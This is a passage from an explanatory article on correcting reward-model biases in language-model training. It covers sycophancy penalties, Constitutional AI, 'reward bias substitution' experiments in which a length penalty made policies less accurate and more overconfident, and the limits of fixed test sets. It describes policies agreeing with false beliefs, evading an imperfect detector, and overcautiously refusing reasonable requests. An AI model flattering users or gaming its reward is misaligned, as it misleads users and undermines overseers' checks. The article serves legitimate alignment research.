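If a program can detect a feature, a developer can simply subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops reward training from making a policy more sycophantic. They apply it only when a response agrees with a user's false belief:

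penalty = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

As in the formula for the growth of agreement, m₁ is the average weight exp(r/β) of the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary reward training, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the training achieved.

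In the earlier Great Wall example, every agreeing answer scored 0.20 and every correcting answer scored zero. The penalty is therefore 0.20 for any β, and the policy still agrees with the myth 30% of the time, as the reference model did. In the version where a few corrections were exceptionally tactful, the penalty is 0.17 when β is 1 and zero when β is 0.1, because the stronger optimisation at the lower β favours the tactful corrections even without a penalty. A developer who changes β therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

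Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Either version needs a program that recognises both a false belief and agreement with it. An answer can support the myth without stating it, for example by describing the view that astronauts enjoy, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The penalty also only prevents agreement from rising above the reference model's 30%, so a developer who wanted to lower it further would need a larger penalty.

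### Replacing the raters' judgements

If the bias comes from the raters, a developer can use fewer of their judgements. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares responses according to written principles, and its choices serve as training data on harmlessness. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting such methods, because explicit rules need not reflect the raters' preference for agreement.

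The judging model has its own biases, though, such as the preference for flattering answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in chatbot judges. Those judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. A principle such as "do not endorse a false claim" might reduce the flattery, but only if the judge can identify the claim as false. Written principles have the advantage that anyone can read and dispute them, whereas a rater's reasons usually go unrecorded. But a principle that favours shorter answers acts as a length penalty and can have the same side effects as a numerical one.

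### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what those side effects can be. Reward bias substitution happens when removing one bias from a reward pushes the policy towards another. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and GRPO, with β at 0.02. From each response's reward they subtracted

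λ × number of tokens / 100

They trained four policies with different random seeds at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). They then gave the policies multiple-choice questions and open trivia questions. For the trivia questions, each policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
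| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended. But with λ at 8, the policies became much less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Their stated confidence also predicted less well which answers were right. Reward training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

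Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by saying that the reward model probably gives confident text higher scores. A length penalty also discourages hedges, because they use tokens. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which lowers the score by 0.72 points when λ is 8, on top of whatever the reward model deducts for hedging.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the difference between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The experiment does not show why the policies stopped producing correct answers that they had produced before, or whether they refused more questions. The researchers also did not measure how strongly the reward model favours stated confidence. The loss of accuracy varied between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval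 from 29% to 52% at λ = 8. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### An example with two features

A simplified case shows how correcting one feature can change another. Suppose that length and confidence follow bell curves among the reference model's responses, each with a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, so longer responses tend to be less confident. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, although neither makes an answer better.

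With a reward like this one, the exact solution is the same pair of bell curves with different averages:

shift in length = (length weight + correlation × confidence weight) / β

shift in confidence = (confidence weight + correlation × length weight) / β

With β at 1, length shifts by 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 standard deviations, and confidence shifts by 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The reward model rewards confidence, but it also rewards length, and longer responses are less confident, so the two effects on confidence cancel.

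Now the developer finds the length bias and sets the length weight to zero. Length shifts by −0.25 and confidence by 0.5. Responses no longer get longer, so the correction appears to have worked, but the policy has become more confident than the reference model. The reward model's weight on confidence has not changed, so inspecting the reward model would not reveal a new bias.

The side effect depends on the reference model, as the table shows for the same two reward models.

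| Correlation of length and confidence | Shifts before the correction (length, confidence) | Shifts after the correction (length, confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75, 0 | −0.25, 0.5 |
| 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.25, 1 | 0.25, 0.5 |

The correction raises confidence in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third. A weaker correction would do less harm in the first row. With a length weight of 0.25 instead of zero, average length would match the reference model's and confidence would rise by 0.375. Only removing both weights would prevent shifts in both length and confidence.

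Real features can be linked in this way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not measurably encourage it in the training experiment.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

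To judge a correction, a developer has to know whether true quality changed and whether any other unwanted feature changed. Lamparth and colleagues name the possible outcomes as follows.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
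| Falls | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

They count a shift in either direction, so a correction that happened to reduce a second bias would also be a contaminated success. The outcome can also depend on which texts a developer uses to estimate how much to subtract. In one simulation, changing only those texts turned a harmful substitution into a contaminated success.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as the pairs in RewardBench 2. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an over-correction. Their proof extends the two-feature example to a reward that is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. The reference model changes, while the test responses, their scores before and after the correction,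 and their true quality stay the same. Here is a version of their construction with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |

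The test set is identical in all four cases, so every score calculated from it is identical too. A larger test set or knowledge of the true quality of every response in it would not help, because the missing information is how the features vary together in the text that the policy starts from.

A developer can avoid the failure described in the proof by drawing the test responses from the reference model and weighting each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference model rarely produces. The proof also shows only that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues cite Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models and found that accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and at 0.61 with those of reinforcement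 learning. Fixed tests are therefore reasonable for discarding bad reward models, but they are poor evidence that a correction has worked.

A test can make a length correction look more successful than it is. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve to reward against length over many prompts and subtract it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models. On general chatbot requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-N sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the five reward models, which is another over-correction. On mathematics problems, one reward model chose a correct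 answer from 64 drafts 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after.

Removing a direction from the reward model did better in the same test. It reduced the correlation within prompts to 0.04 and raised average accuracy in mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all the gain came from the oldest reward model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. Three of the comparison's authors also helped devise the better method, so the comparison is not fully independent.

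Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases. None reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Twelve reported an improvement in the trained policy but did not track a stated set of other unwanted features. Some of these corrections may have fully worked, but the published results are not enough to show it.

### Checking the trained policy

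A better check is to train two policies, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and compare their answers to prompts that neither saw in training. Both start from the same reference model and train with the same prompts, β and number of steps. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with at least one reference model from a different family, because the same correction can help one model and harm another. They also recommend tracking at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.

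| What to track | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| Length | Average number of tokens |
| Confidence | Stated probability of being right, compared with actual accuracy |
| Sycophancy | How often the policy accepts a false claim, or drops a right answer when the user objects |
| Correctness | Accuracy on open questions as well as multiple-choice ones |

The last row matters because multiple-choice accuracy alone would not have shown the harm in the length-penalty experiment. The measure of quality should also be independent of the reward, because a language model that both supplies the reward and judges the result will make the same mistakes in both roles.

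The developer should also compare the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. A bias may then shrink only because training has become weaker, and any improvements will shrink with it.

If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the correction. If some fraction works better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the feature probably carried useful information. Length often carries such information, since a request for detailed instructions needs a longer answer than a request for a date.

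With two rewards, two reference models and four random seeds, the check takes 16 training runs. This is practical for a model of three billion parameters but takes a lot of compute for the largest ones. Best-of-N sampling is a substitute that needs less compute. A developer can generate 64 responses to each of 500 prompts with each reference model, 64,000 responses in all, and reuse them to test any number of corrections. But this method can only select from responses the reference models already write, so it may miss changes that build up over a long training run.

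Small changes are also hard to detect. In the length-penalty experiment, the share of right answers that the policies abandoned had a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a modest rise in sycophancy could have gone unnoticed. Tracking more features increases the risk of false alarms. If a developer tests 20 unchanged features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer substitutions. A developer can repeat the comparison with new seeds to see which alarms persist.

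No list of features is complete, so a clean result means only that no tracked feature replaced the original bias. The new bias can be hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues describe how Miao and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a similar length penalty and a different reward model, and the policies became too cautious and refused reasonable requests. However, the researchers showed this through examples and did not measure it against policies trained without the penalty.

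Automatic searches can suggest features to add. Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one on the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. It scored rewritten responses of equal length and found ten features that the reward model scored higher but a leading language model judged worse, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details, and a made-up quotation from a named official. The search did not cover stated confidence, which shifted in the length-penalty experiment.

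A good measure of quality can help a developer detect problems caused by features that nobody has named. A developer who had never thought of measuring confidence would still have seen accuracy fall on open questions. The liveliness of a newsletter paragraph has no such measure, but a developer can ask people to read paragraphs from both policies, without saying which is which, and describe any differences they notice. If several readers mention the same difference, the developer can start counting how often it appears.
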